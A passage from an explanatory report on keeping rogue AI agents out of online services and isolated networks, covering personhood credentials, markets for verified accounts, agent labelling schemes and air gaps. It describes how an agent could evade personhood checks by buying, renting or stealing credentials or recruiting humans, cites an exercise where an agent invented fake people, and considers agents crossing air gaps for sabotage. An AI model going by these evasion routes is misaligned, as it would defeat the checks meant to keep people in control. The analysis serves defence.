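Checking a list that long would be slow, so systems summarise it with a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output to the input. The issuer hashes the public keys in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one number remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and World ID's *world_id_primitives* documentation lists one among the protocol's parts. Ana's phone needs only about 30 intermediate values to prove that her key is in a tree of a billion, and the zero-knowledge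 proof hides those values too.

So far the forum knows that Ana is a member, but it can't tell whether she has already signed up. For this the phone computes a tag, which cryptographers call a nullifier:

n = H(secret, site)

Here H is a hash function, "secret" is Ana's private key and "site" is the forum's name. On the forum her tag might be 4821 (real ones have dozens of digits). If she tries to open a second account, the phone computes 4821 again, and the forum finds it in its records. On a dating site the same secret gives an unrelated number, say 9067. Without the secret, nobody can tell that 4821 and 9067 belong to the same person.

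The zero-knowledge proof has to cover the tag too, or Ana could send a random number each time and open as many accounts as she liked. She therefore proves the full statement "I know a secret whose public key is on the list, and hashing that secret with this site's name gives n." A site that wants to allow three accounts per person can include a counter from 1 to 3 in the hash. Adler and colleagues trace the idea to early research on electronic cash, which used unique numbers to stop people from spending the same coin twice.

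World, the project behind the Orb, began with a similar design. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, a copy of part of the project's white paper, describes a single set of public keys on the Ethereum blockchain, one for each enrolled user.

The simple formula is safe only if nobody can guess the secret. If the tag came from an email address or a passport number, anyone could hash every likely address or number until one matched. A key held by a server would stop outsiders from doing this, but the server could still do it. The proposal *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF*, posted on a forum for Ethereum research, therefore spreads the work over several servers. In the version described by Ethereum IPTF, a group working on privacy for that blockchain, the user's phone disguises the input, each server applies its share of a key, and the phone combines enough of the answers to obtain the tag. No server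 sees the input or holds the whole key.

The formula also works badly with lost phones and renewals. If Ana gets a new private key, all her tags change, and every ban against her lapses. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that since April 2026 World's users have had accounts that let them replace their keys and recover access. According to the documentation in World ID's *world-id-proof*, World's code now gets its tags with the help of outside servers, which presumably ties each tag to the account rather than to the user's current key. The tag now depends on the action as well as the user and the site, so opening an account and voting in a poll on the same site produce different tags.

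Unlinkability applies only to the credential. Two websites can still recognise Ana by her browser settings or email address, and Adler and colleagues don't claim that personhood credentials prevent this.

### What the credential rests on

The cryptography ensures that each key on the list produces one tag per site, but whether each key belongs to a different person depends on how the issuer checks people at enrolment.

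| Root of trust | Example | What it assumes | How it fails | Enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | World ID | Bodies differ measurably, and the scanner is honest | False matches, missed duplicates, tampered scanners | About 17.9 million people (April 2026) |
| Government identity | EU digital identity wallet | State records are accurate and the state is honest | Several documents per person, invented people, people without documents | Member states have until the end of 2026 to offer a wallet |
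| Vouching | BrightID | People vouch only for real people they know | Separate circles vouch for the same person; fake people vouch for one another | Far below World ID |
| Simultaneous meetings | Pseudonym parties, Encointer | Nobody can be in two places at once | Collusion within a group, poor attendance | Local communities |
| Device attestation | Security chips in phones | Devices are costly enough to limit their number | One person owns many devices | No enrolment of people; most recent phones qualify |

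World ID is the largest scheme built specifically to prove personhood. A new user visits a device called an Orb, which photographs the eyes and face, checks that a live human is present, and turns the pattern of the iris into a string of bits called an iris code. It then sends the encrypted images to the user's phone and deletes its own copies. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* includes World's claim that the entire process happens on the device.

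That is hard to reconcile with the uniqueness check, because an iris code can show that someone is unique only if somebody compares it with everyone else's. WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service* describes an older design in which a server run by Tools for Humanity, the Orb's maker, compared the codes. Tools for Humanity now splits the codes into fragments and protects them with multi-party computation, which lets several computers produce a joint result without any of them seeing all the data. This is much better than one readable database, but some record of every enrolled iris still has to exist.

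The scheme also depends on trustworthy hardware. *The Orb's Eye*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, lists compromised Orbs among the risks. A compromised Orb could do more damage than any number of individual cheats, because it could submit invented iris codes, which match nobody and so would pass the uniqueness check. Publishing the Orb's plans helps outsiders inspect it but, as Adler and colleagues note, doesn't fully establish whether a particular device is sound.

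World counts app users as well as people who have had their eyes scanned. In February 2026 it had nearly 40 million app users and had scanned the eyes of just over 17 million people, according to Biometric Update. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gives the most recent count of sign-ups, 17.9 million, of whom about 1.1 million live in North America. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* gave 12.35 million verified people a year earlier. At that rate of growth, World would need well over a century to reach its target of a billion.

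Growth could speed up if more services ask for the credential. On 18 October 2026, World announced that Zoom and several financial firms would use it (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). To confirm their identity in a video call, a participant uses their phone's camera, and an app checks the image against the encrypted record from the Orb. A blue badge then appears on the screen. The badge also indicates that participants are who they claim to be, so this use goes beyond anonymous proof of personhood.

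Governments have a head start because they have already enrolled most of the world's population. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to the World Bank figure that Adler and colleagues cite. Modern passports carry a chip with data signed by the state. A phone can read the chip and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the passport is genuine, so a private issuer can base a personhood credential on passports without the state's help.

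Documents are less reliable for showing that two applicants are different people. Some people hold two passports, and a renewed passport usually has a new number. WorldDAO's *Solving PoP at Scale* argues that matching documents by name and address produces too many errors for a worldwide system. World has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the argument seems right for an issuer that accepts documents from every country. The argument is much weaker for a single state that gives each resident one permanent number.

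The EU wallet is an app that lets people carry a state-issued identity and other documents, and prove single facts such as their age. It isn't a personhood credential, though an issuer could build one on top of it. The document formats the EU first chose carry a fixed signature, which colluding websites could use to recognise a user. Wallets can avoid this by holding a batch of copies and using each once. However, the issuer knows which copies it gave to whom, so it could still identify the user if a website shared its records. Adler and colleagues' second requirement forbids such identification.

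People can vouch for one another without an eye scan or a passport. In BrightID, users confirm people they know, and software examines the resulting network. Adler and colleagues think this kind of system can be good at showing that someone exists but struggles to show that they have enrolled only once, since a person with separate groups of friends might get a credential through each. Fake people can also vouch for one another. The software can look for tight clusters with few links to anyone else, but an agent that befriended real users would escape that test. The agent that invented people in AISI's exercise attempted something similar. The reliability of vouching probably depends on the rule that people must have met in person.

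At a pseudonym party, everyone who wants a credential turns up at an agreed time, and each person present gets one. Because nobody can attend two gatherings at once, the organisers don't need to know who anybody is. Encointer, a project for local digital currencies, randomly assigns participants to small groups that meet simultaneously in different places and confirm one another's presence. The random assignment makes it hard for friends to end up together and vouch for someone who stayed at home. Pseudonym parties are arguably the most private of the schemes, but people have to keep turning up, even when they are ill or at work, and hundreds of millions of people seem unlikely to do that to use a forum.

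Device attestation is the easiest method for users, who may not notice it. A chip in the phone signs a statement that the device is genuine and runs unmodified software. A service can then give the phone anonymous tokens through a protocol such as Privacy Pass. The tokens prove only that a given server created them, as IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance* (2022) specifies. Attestation limits how many accounts someone can open cheaply, but it doesn't show who or what is using the phone. If a suitable second-hand phone costs $50, someone could buy a thousand for $50,000 and have an agent use each one to pose as a different person.

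Only biometrics and government documents seem able to cover a large share of internet users in the next few years. Government documents seem more practical for a website whose users mostly live in one country, because people already have them. A website with users around the world has more reason to use biometrics. The main technical difficulty with biometrics is that checking whether someone has already enrolled gets harder as more people enrol.

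### The odds of a false match

When Ana looks into the scanner, the system compares her iris code with that of every person already enrolled. Call the chance that it wrongly matches her with one particular stranger p. The chance that it does not is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets all N comparisons right is (1 − p)^N, if the errors are independent. It therefore refuses her by mistake with probability

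1 − (1 − p)^N

which for small p is close to 1 − e^(−pN). The result depends on p times N, so a system that grows tenfold needs a false-match rate ten times lower just to stand still.

An error rate of one in a billion is negligible when a phone checks a face against that of its single owner, but not when every newcomer requires a billion comparisons. The table compares that rate with one in 200 billion, for reasons explained below.

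| People enrolled | Wrongly refused, p = 1 in 1 billion | Wrongly refused, p = 1 in 200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 17.9 million (World ID, April 2026) | 1.8% | 0.009% |
| 100 million | 9.5% | 0.05% |
| 1 billion | 63% | 0.5% |
| 8 billion | 99.97% | 3.9% |

At the higher error rate, a system would have turned away about 5 million honest people by the time 100 million had applied. The problem resembles the birthday puzzle, in which a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday. *Searching for Doppelgangers* works through the biometric version. With a false-match rate of one in a billion, a random group of about 37,000 people is more likely than not to contain a pair the system cannot tell apart.

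The lower rate comes from *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (Daugman, 2005). Daugman, who developed the standard method of iris recognition, compared 632,500 iris images from a border-control programme in the Middle East with one another and found a false-match rate below one in 200 billion at reasonable settings. The images form only about 200 billion pairs, so the study could not have demonstrated a much lower rate. If the result carries over to other cameras and populations, an iris system could enrol a billion people and wrongly refuse about one newcomer in 200, which few other biometrics come close to matching.

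The false match rate depends partly on the operator, who chooses the threshold: the proportion of differing bits below which the system declares two iris codes a match. *Searching for Doppelgangers* explains that a slightly stricter threshold removes a large share of the false matches, because the differences between codes from different people fall within a narrow range that hardly varies. An operator can therefore tighten the threshold as the database grows.

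Operators can also combine measurements. If each eye had a false-match rate of one in a million and the errors were independent, requiring both eyes to match would lower the rate to one in a trillion. India's Aadhaar system, which covers more than a billion people, takes ten fingerprints and scans both irises. When an applicant's scan produces a match, the operator can scan the person again or pass the case to a human reviewer instead of refusing enrolment. This is reasonable if one applicant in 200 produces a match, but not if two in three do. Someone who still can't enrol might go to another issuer, which is another reason to have several.

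A stricter threshold makes the system more likely to miss someone who has enrolled before. That error matters more for keeping agents out, since it gives one person two credentials. A cheat can also try repeatedly, whereas an honest newcomer needs to enrol only once. If the system missed 1% of returning people and each visit were independent, someone who came back 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting a second credential. That many visits would take a lot of effort, though, and staff might start to recognise the visitor. Buying or borrowing someone else's credential would usually be easier.

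## How agents get in through verified people

An agent that can't enrol can still get in through someone who has, because a personhood credential shows that somebody enrolled but not who is using the account now. A post under Ana's tag on the humans-only forum may come from Ana, from someone who bought or stole her credential, or from an agent that she switched on herself. The forum receives the same valid tag in every case.

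### Markets for verified accounts

Vendors already sell the means to verify fake accounts. Many platforms text new users a code to enter, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell these codes in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of their prices. In the year to July 2025, the average price of a code was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% of the time with another.

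Stricter identity checks raise the price of verified accounts but don't stop people from selling them. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* surveys websites that claim to sell accounts that have already passed a customer identity check, for services ranging from email and social media to rented servers. The server accounts matter most here, because agents in AISI's early tests struggled with the provider's identity check when they tried to rent computing power.

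The evidence on personhood credentials is thinner. In 2023 Gizmodo, citing the Chinese outlet BlockBeats, reported that people in China were buying iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. World (then called Worldcoin) replied that people were trading verified World IDs rather than iris scans. It had detected several hundred cases of this fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*. About 1.7 million people had signed up by then, so the detected cases came to a few hundredths of one percent, though the true share was presumably higher.

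More recently, Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* reports that ZachXBT, a pseudonymous cryptocurrency fraud investigator, shared a screenshot of verified World accounts on sale for as little as $0.50, far below the earlier figure. This is weak evidence, because an advertisement doesn't show that the accounts worked or that the seller had many of them. If the price is real, though, a verified account that required an eye scan costs about twice as much as an American text-message code and a tenth as much as a Japanese one.

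| What the buyer gets | Reported price | Cost of 1,000 accounts on one site |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message code, Britain | $0.10 | $100 |
| Text-message code, United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| Text-message code, Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| World ID, 2023 report | $30 | $30,000 |
| World account, ZachXBT's screenshot | $0.50 | $500 |

The figures in the last column hold only if every purchase works, the site allows one account per credential, and the price stays constant. A constant price is doubtful for credentials. A vendor can get more phone numbers by ordering SIM cards, but to get more World IDs, the vendor has to find more people willing to part with theirs. Large orders should therefore push the price up.

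Governments can also reduce the supply of verifications for sale. Britain outlawed SIM farms in April 2025. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of verifications registered there but still sold those from other countries. This suggests a problem for credentials that work worldwide. If a forum accepts World IDs without learning where their holders live, buyers will get them from whichever country has the cheapest ones, and strict enforcement in another country, such as Japan, won't help the forum much.

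### People paid to stay verified

Letting credentials expire works badly against a seller who rents one out and is willing to renew it each time it expires.

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, gave each person one account, required members to prove periodically that they were unique humans, and paid them rewards. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traces the experiment up to a crisis in May 2022. Idena succeeded in verifying humans, but members soon formed hidden pools. A few pools were cooperative, while "puppeteers" controlled most of the pools and at best paid the members for repeatedly proving their uniqueness.

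By May 2022, 23 entities, or less than 0.6% of the total, controlled at least 40% of the accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that filtering out bots had exposed a harder problem, "filtering humans acting like bots", which they could not separate from collusion.

Idena's members had an unusually strong reason to hand over their accounts, because an account earned money just by existing. A forum membership doesn't, so a forum would probably lose a much smaller share of its accounts. But the puppeteers were presumably people, who could recruit and manage only a limited number of others. An agent with money could do the same job through messages and payments, at any hour and in any language.

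An agent might not need money either. It could ask a verified acquaintance to post something, which is a smaller favour than accepting unfamiliar code, as the agent in AISI's exercise asked a project to do. No personhood check can detect this, because a real person is making the post.

### Stolen logins

A thief would find it easier to take over Ana's forum account than to copy her credential, because many websites would probably check personhood only at sign-up and rely on a password after that.

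*Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* (Lee) reports that 41% of logins across Cloudflare's network use leaked credentials. Many of these logins must come from honest people who never changed an old password, so the figure is a better guide to how many accounts are exposed than to how many have been stolen. In the week before the announcement, Cloudflare caught an average of 6.9 billion suspicious login attempts a day.

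An agent may not need the password. After Ana logs in, the forum leaves a small file in her browser so that she doesn't have to log in again on every page. Until the session expires, anyone with a copy of that file can use the forum as Ana. A worm like the one Guan's team built could presumably take over a laptop and pass as its owner on any account that was open.

Websites can respond by asking for a fresh proof before a risky action. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World's new tools for banks check that a live person is in front of the camera. This is stronger than a credential because it shows that someone is there at the time of the action, and it should stop an agent that has only a stolen session. A bank can reasonably require this check for a large transfer, but a forum could hardly require it for every comment. An accomplice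 paid to help the agent would also pass the check.

### Agents that act with permission

The most common reason an agent uses a verified account may soon be that the owner asked it to. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that carry out a user's instructions by operating a browser or computer in the cloud. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

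Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That is about nine accounts for every person World had signed up in North America by April, though not everyone with an account will use Muse regularly. Other companies are making it easier for agents to log in as their users. Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents, has partnered with the password manager 1Password to let agents use the same password vaults as people (Browserbase, *Showing up on the web with agent identity*).

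Whether this counts as a failure of the gate depends on what the website is for. A shop loses little if Ana's agent orders her shoes. As Cloudflare puts it, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." But on a forum that promises human conversation, a member who lets an agent write all her posts defeats the purpose, and the forum can't tell from her credential that this is happening.

Delegation also creates a risk that the trade in credentials doesn't. A buyer has to collect credentials one at a time, but the operator of a personal agent has access to millions of people's accounts at once. Suppose 1% of 10 million Muse users had connected their agents to a particular forum. A faulty update could then make 100,000 verified accounts misbehave together without anyone buying or stealing credentials.

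### What the gate still limits

If each credential allows k accounts on a site, an attacker with m credentials can open at most mk accounts there. Without the gate, the number is unlimited. Suppose the forum has 100 million members, allows one account each, and 0.1% of members lend or lose their credentials. Agents could then use up to 100,000 accounts, or 300,000 if the forum allowed three per person.

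The 0.1% figure is only an illustration. World's detected fraud in 2023 was lower, and Idena's concentration of accounts was hundreds of times higher, so the actual figure depends heavily on what members gain by giving up control of their accounts.

The number of accounts also understates how much agents can do, because agents don't get tired. If the forum's other 99.9 million members each post once every ten days, they write about 10 million posts a day. If agents use each of the 100,000 accounts to post ten times a day, they write a million, or 9% of the total. Adler and colleagues point out that a site can set rate limits for each credential. A limit of one post a day would reduce the agents' share to 1% and inconvenience few ordinary members.

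Bans also cost the attacker more, because each replacement account needs a new credential. If moderators remove half the false accounts every month, an attacker needs 500 new credentials a month to keep 1,000 accounts running. Those would cost $15,000 at the 2023 price and $250 at the price in ZachXBT's screenshot. The gate is much more effective at the higher price, so making credentials hard to sell is probably as important as making them hard to forge.

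All of this helps against mass impersonation, such as a fake crowd in a poll or thousands of invented reviews. It helps much less against an agent that needs only one account to win one person's trust. The AISI agent invented only a few people, so it would have needed only a few credentials if the code project it targeted had required one from every contributor. Even at $30 each, the cost would have been trivial. The agent would also have had to find a seller, and it might have failed or attracted attention while looking. The 100,000 open entries would be scattered among strangers, and most attackers would find only a small share of them.

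### Admitting agents under a label

Many users want their agents to act for them, so several companies are trying to let agents in openly, with proof of whom they work for. World's version is AgentKit, a toolkit that lets verified people delegate their World ID to an agent, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

Exa's *World AgentKit*, the documentation for a search service that accepts these proofs, shows how a single request works. Ana first gives her agent a wallet, a pair of cryptographic keys that can also hold digital money. She confirms in World's app that the wallet belongs to her agent, and the app's registration tool records this in AgentBook, a public register on World's blockchain.

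When the agent sends Exa a search, the server replies that payment is required and includes a challenge, a short message with Exa's address, the time and a number that Exa will not use again. The agent signs the challenge with its private key and sends the request again. The one-time number prevents anyone who copies the signed message from using it later.

Exa then confirms that the signature matches the wallet and looks the wallet up in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous number standing for Ana. Finally, it checks how many free requests have been made under that number this month. If there have been fewer than 100, the agent gets its results. Otherwise, it has to pay. A second agent of Ana's would share the same allowance because requests are counted per person.

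World tested the same idea in June 2026 by offering 500 free hats that only the agents of verified people could order. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI* reports that people in four countries claimed all 500, one each, and that nobody got a second hat by using extra agents. But few people would have a reason to buy a stranger's identity for a free hat, so the trial is a poor guide to what would happen with concert tickets or votes.

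There are few published results from larger platforms that have agreed to use World ID, such as Zoom. In 2025, X tried a different kind of label, showing the country an account comes from. The Cambridge researchers recommend such labels but say that many of the vendors they studied sell ways around them.

AgentKit's proof shows that a verified person registered the wallet, but not whether Ana wanted this search or what else she has allowed the agent to do. If the agent stopped following her instructions, its signature would still be valid.

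The 2025 position paper *AI agents need authenticated delegation* argues that people should delegate authority explicitly, agents should identify themselves as AI, and systems should enforce limits on what each agent may do. A shop could then reject a $5,000 order from an agent whose owner had authorised only $100, even if the signature was genuine. Such limits would contain a delegated agent that went wrong, which proof of human backing alone can't do.

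### Labelling the operator and the user

Another approach is to identify the company that runs the agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main body for internet standards, is developing a method for this called Web Bot Auth. The company publishes a public key, and its agents sign their requests with the matching private key. The website checks the signature, which Browserbase compares to a passport, and decides what to do. Lee's *The age of agents* supports extending the method from ordinary bots to agents because individual users now direct them too. Cloudflare planned to let its business customers set one rule for all signed agents.

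Somebody has to decide which signatures to trust. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare's list is centralised. An operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and send enough traffic, and it is dropped from the list if its traffic stops. Meta and OpenAI can easily meet these conditions, but someone who runs a single OpenClaw agent at home probably can't, even if that agent is honest.

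An operator's signature also doesn't distinguish between its users. If one Muse user commits fraud, a shop that recognises only Muse has to tolerate the fraud or block every Muse user. Cloudflare's Hashed User ID is meant to solve this. When someone logs in, Cloudflare hashes the username to produce an identifier specific to that website. The shop can then block that identifier and keep serving the agent's other users.

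The identifier resembles the tag that Ana's credential produces for each site, but it comes from a username, which is easy to replace. A banned user can get a new identifier by opening a new account. Combining the identifier with a personhood credential would prevent this, except when the user obtains someone else's credential. The identifier also applies only to people who log in.

In November, Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) proposed open standards for the whole problem. Its main principle, as Rijo (2026) summarises it in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, is that a website should be able to recognise a user who comes through an agent and hold that user accountable as if they had visited directly. A new coalition will take the work to the IETF, though Cloudflare hasn't named its members. Cloudflare sells tools for managing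 agent traffic, so it has a commercial interest in this approach, but the underlying complaint seems fair, because a site often can't tell which customer an agent is working for.

### Refusing agents without a label

A rogue agent won't label itself. It will try to look like a person using a browser, so the labels will identify only the agents that cooperate.

Labels for agents can't keep rogue agents out unless websites can also verify people. Supporters of labels can rightly reply that a website is free to turn away anything unlabelled, but the website would still need a way to recognise people, or an agent could claim to be one. Human visitors would have to show a personhood credential, which a rogue agent would then have to buy, steal or borrow. That is still an improvement, because the agent would face a price and a limit on how many accounts it can open.

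Existing services don't refuse unlabelled agents. An agent that isn't in AgentBook can still use Exa if it pays. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* explains that a paying agent without a valid proof gets a standard browser, while one with a valid proof gets a browser that bot-protection companies recognise.

Businesses have good reasons to be this lenient. Automated traffic already exceeds human traffic, and according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it. A shop that rejected every unlabelled visitor would lose customers to one that didn't. Refusal seems more realistic for a few actions where mistakes could do serious harm, such as renting a server, moving money or contributing code to widely used software, though most providers would still have to take part for it to work.

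Labels are more useful when an agent goes wrong after its owner has registered it, because its signature then identifies someone who can act. Meta runs Muse on its own systems and could presumably shut down a misbehaving agent on every website at once. Nobody has the same power over an OpenClaw agent on a home computer if its owner isn't paying attention.

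## Air gaps: networks with no outside connection

Checks on accounts do not protect a machine that an agent can attack directly. The most thorough protection for such a machine is an air gap, which means it has no network connection to the outside. According to the security company ESET (2021), operators use air gaps to protect systems such as pipelines, power grids, voting systems and nuclear centrifuges. *Mind The Gap* (2024) adds medical records, court documents and fingerprints as data that might belong behind an air gap.

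### Working across the gap

The American government runs separate networks for classified material. SIPRNet carries information classified up to secret, and JWICS carries top-secret intelligence. Both have their own computers and cabling, and encryption protects their traffic where it shares long-distance lines. An analyst who also needs the ordinary internet usually has a second computer for it. Top-secret terminals are in guarded rooms where staff may not bring phones, and everyone with an account has passed a background check.

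Neither network is fully air-gapped, because both have "only the thinnest of connections to the public internet", as Shachtman wrote in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (2010). Complete isolation would make them much less useful, because analysts need fresh maps, foreign news and software updates, and their reports have to reach people elsewhere. Almost every isolated network has some way of moving data across the gap, and its security depends largely on how well the owner controls those transfers.

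The simplest way to move data across an air gap is to carry it on a USB drive or disc. Careful organisations record where each drive came from and scan it on a separate computer before connecting it to the isolated network. ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports wherever possible, cleaning every drive, and preventing programs from running directly from a drive.

A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only. A common design uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so a stolen password or software fault can't reverse the flow. But the receiver can't report lost data, so the sender has to add redundant data or send everything more than once.

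The right direction for a diode depends on what the owner fears. An intelligence agency worried about leaks would let news and updates in and nothing out. A rogue agent that the inspectors missed could still get in, but it couldn't send anything back. A power company worried about interference would let readings from the control room out to the office and no commands back in, which should stop a rogue agent from entering over that link.

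Where data has to go both ways, an organisation can set up a gateway that accepts only a few kinds of file. Software checks each file against a strict format, scans it for malware and may rebuild it, for example by turning a document into pictures of its pages. A person may also have to approve anything that leaves the secret side. These checks work well for simple data such as temperature readings but badly for programs, because nobody can reliably tell what a large program will do by inspecting it. Isolated networks still need software updates, so if the agent in AISI's exercise had got its code into a widely used project, staff might eventually have carried that code across a gap themselves.

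Isolation also makes problems harder to notice. Security products normally send their makers data about suspicious files, but they can't do this from an air-gapped network. ESET thinks this delays the discovery of new malware.

### What has crossed

In 2008 a worm called agent.btz got onto the American military's classified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote that it arrived on a flash drive inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm even reached JWICS, according to a Washington Post article discussed in emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks*. The Associated Press (2010) reported that Lynn called it the most significant breach of American military computers ever.

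It is unclear how long agent.btz spread before anyone noticed, but Shachtman reports that the clean-up took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, the head of Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and couldn't get an answer for over a month. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but some officers who had worked on the clean-up doubted this, and the worm was a variant of one that the security firm Symantec had rated a very low risk. Nobody established whether any information got out. The network had so few outside connections that the worm would have had difficulty sending any, so the isolation may have prevented a theft even though it failed to keep the worm out.

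After a flash drive breached its IT security in 2008, the Pentagon banned thumb drives and similar devices from November 2008 to February 2010. IEEE Spectrum's *DoD Confirms Flash Drive Breached its IT Security in 2008* lists digital cameras, printers and handheld computers among the suspended equipment, which suggests the ban disrupted a lot of ordinary work. The breach also helped bring about Cyber Command, which coordinates the defence of military networks. The ban didn't stop Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, from copying whole databases onto removable media and giving them to WikiLeaks.

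Stuxnet is the best-known case of sabotage across an air gap. Security researchers uncovered it in June 2010, after its main versions had been spreading for about a year, and an older version dates from 2007 or earlier. The malware reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, almost certainly on removable media, and damaged the centrifuges there. Outside analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of them. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. Microsoft patched the Windows flaws Stuxnet had exploited, and operators of industrial plants elsewhere began to treat malware as a physical danger.

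In 2021, ESET compared the 17 malware toolkits then known to target air-gapped systems. All used USB drives to cross the air gap, all targeted Windows, and all were built for spying, though at least one could also carry out sabotage. ESET attributes them all to well-resourced groups of the kind that states usually back. Some seem to have needed an accomplice on site. Several went undiscovered for years, and SecurityWeek dates one, USBStealer, to 2005, nine years before it became public. Laboratory researchers have also shown that an infected isolated computer can leak data through physical signals, but ESET found no confirmed use of such signals in a real attack. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the most recent laboratory demonstration.

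Similar campaigns have continued. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spying group that targeted isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019. ESET identified that attack only after May 2022, when it found the group using a newer toolset against a government organisation in an EU country. The group continued to use that toolset there until March 2024. In December 2025 the security firm Zscaler discovered a North Korean campaign, which Park describes in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (2026). That campaign also used removable media to carry commands and information across the gap, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*.

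A recent Japanese case may not have involved a deliberate attack. From spring 2024 until February 2025, the Japanese army used infected USB drives on computers, including some separated from the internet. Leaked documents indicate that staff connected the drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data, as Cluley reports in *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (2026). Online shops were selling counterfeit drives with the same malware already on them. The defence ministry said the malware could only copy itself and didn't steal or send anything.

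In September 2026, the army reported that a soldier had brought in the malware-infected USB drive against the rules, according to 三村 (2026), *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (in Japanese). The army then registered the drive as official equipment during an earthquake relief operation, and staff skipped the virus checks required before each use. The army will now record where each drive came from and enforce the checks. The government also planned a survey of how local authorities use USB drives, Nakanishi reported in *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident* (2026).

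In all these cases the malware travelled on removable media, usually carried by someone who didn't know it was there. Better cabling or a stronger firewall would have made little difference. Manning's case is different, because background checks and locked rooms don't stop someone who already has permission to be there. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (2026) describes insiders as a threat to India's air-gapped defence networks too.

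Air gaps do offer protection. The 17 known toolkits for attacking air-gapped networks appeared over about 15 years, and they are far fewer than the malware that attacks connected computers. Some of the difference must come from breaches that nobody has found, but the effort required probably explains more of it. ESET noted in 2024 that only well-resourced groups had developed such tools. If AI made them much easier to develop, air gaps would lose some of this protection even if no agent ever crossed one itself.

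### What an agent changes

Ordinary malware behind an air gap has little or no contact with the people who control it. About half of the toolkits in ESET's 2021 study could only send data out, so their operators had to program every task in advance. The others could receive new commands, but only when somebody carried a drive across the gap, and most understood just a few, such as copying certain files.

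An agent that carries its own model is just as cut off from its operator, but it can still reason. It could read the manuals and configuration files on the computers it reached and decide what to do next, much as the worm in the Guan study chose its own attacks.

An agent's ability to work things out for itself matters more for sabotage than for spying behind an air gap, because a spy still needs a connection to get stolen files out and a saboteur doesn't. Stuxnet's developers had to know beforehand what equipment the plant used and how its engineers had set it up, which presumably took a lot of intelligence work. An agent might be able to learn some of this on site, so the scarcity of sabotage behind air gaps so far may be poor evidence about the future. However, damaging a particular machine can take specialist knowledge, and small models still make elementary mistakes.

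The agent would also need a computer that can run its model. With a typical model, the computer has to read all the weights from memory to produce each token. An office computer that reads 40 gigabytes a second could therefore produce about five tokens a second with an 8-gigabyte model. It could write a 1,000-token plan in a little over three minutes, much less time than the agent would wait for the next USB drive. But an old control computer with 4 gigabytes of memory couldn't hold the model.

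A model running on an office computer would be fairly easy to notice. Staff at the Japanese headquarters found their worm because one computer had become unusually slow, and a language model would use far more of a machine's capacity than a simple worm. A defender who can't rely on reports from outside could still measure memory and processor use on every machine. Control computers tend to do the same work every day, so a sudden change should stand out.

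A rogue agent has no obvious reason to cross an air gap on its own initiative. An agent seeking money or more computing power would find plenty of both on the open internet and lose access to them behind the gap. The more likely danger is that a person or government aims an agent at a particular plant. Once inside, the agent would be beyond its sender's reach, and only people on site could shut it down.

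### How long the weights take to cross

An agent's size protects a network only if the agent has to be transferred over a slow connection. The transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the link's speed. An 8-gigabyte model contains 64 billion bits, so a link that carries 1 million bits a second (1 Mbit/s) needs 64,000 seconds, or about 18 hours. The table compares this link with a USB drive that copies 50 megabytes a second.

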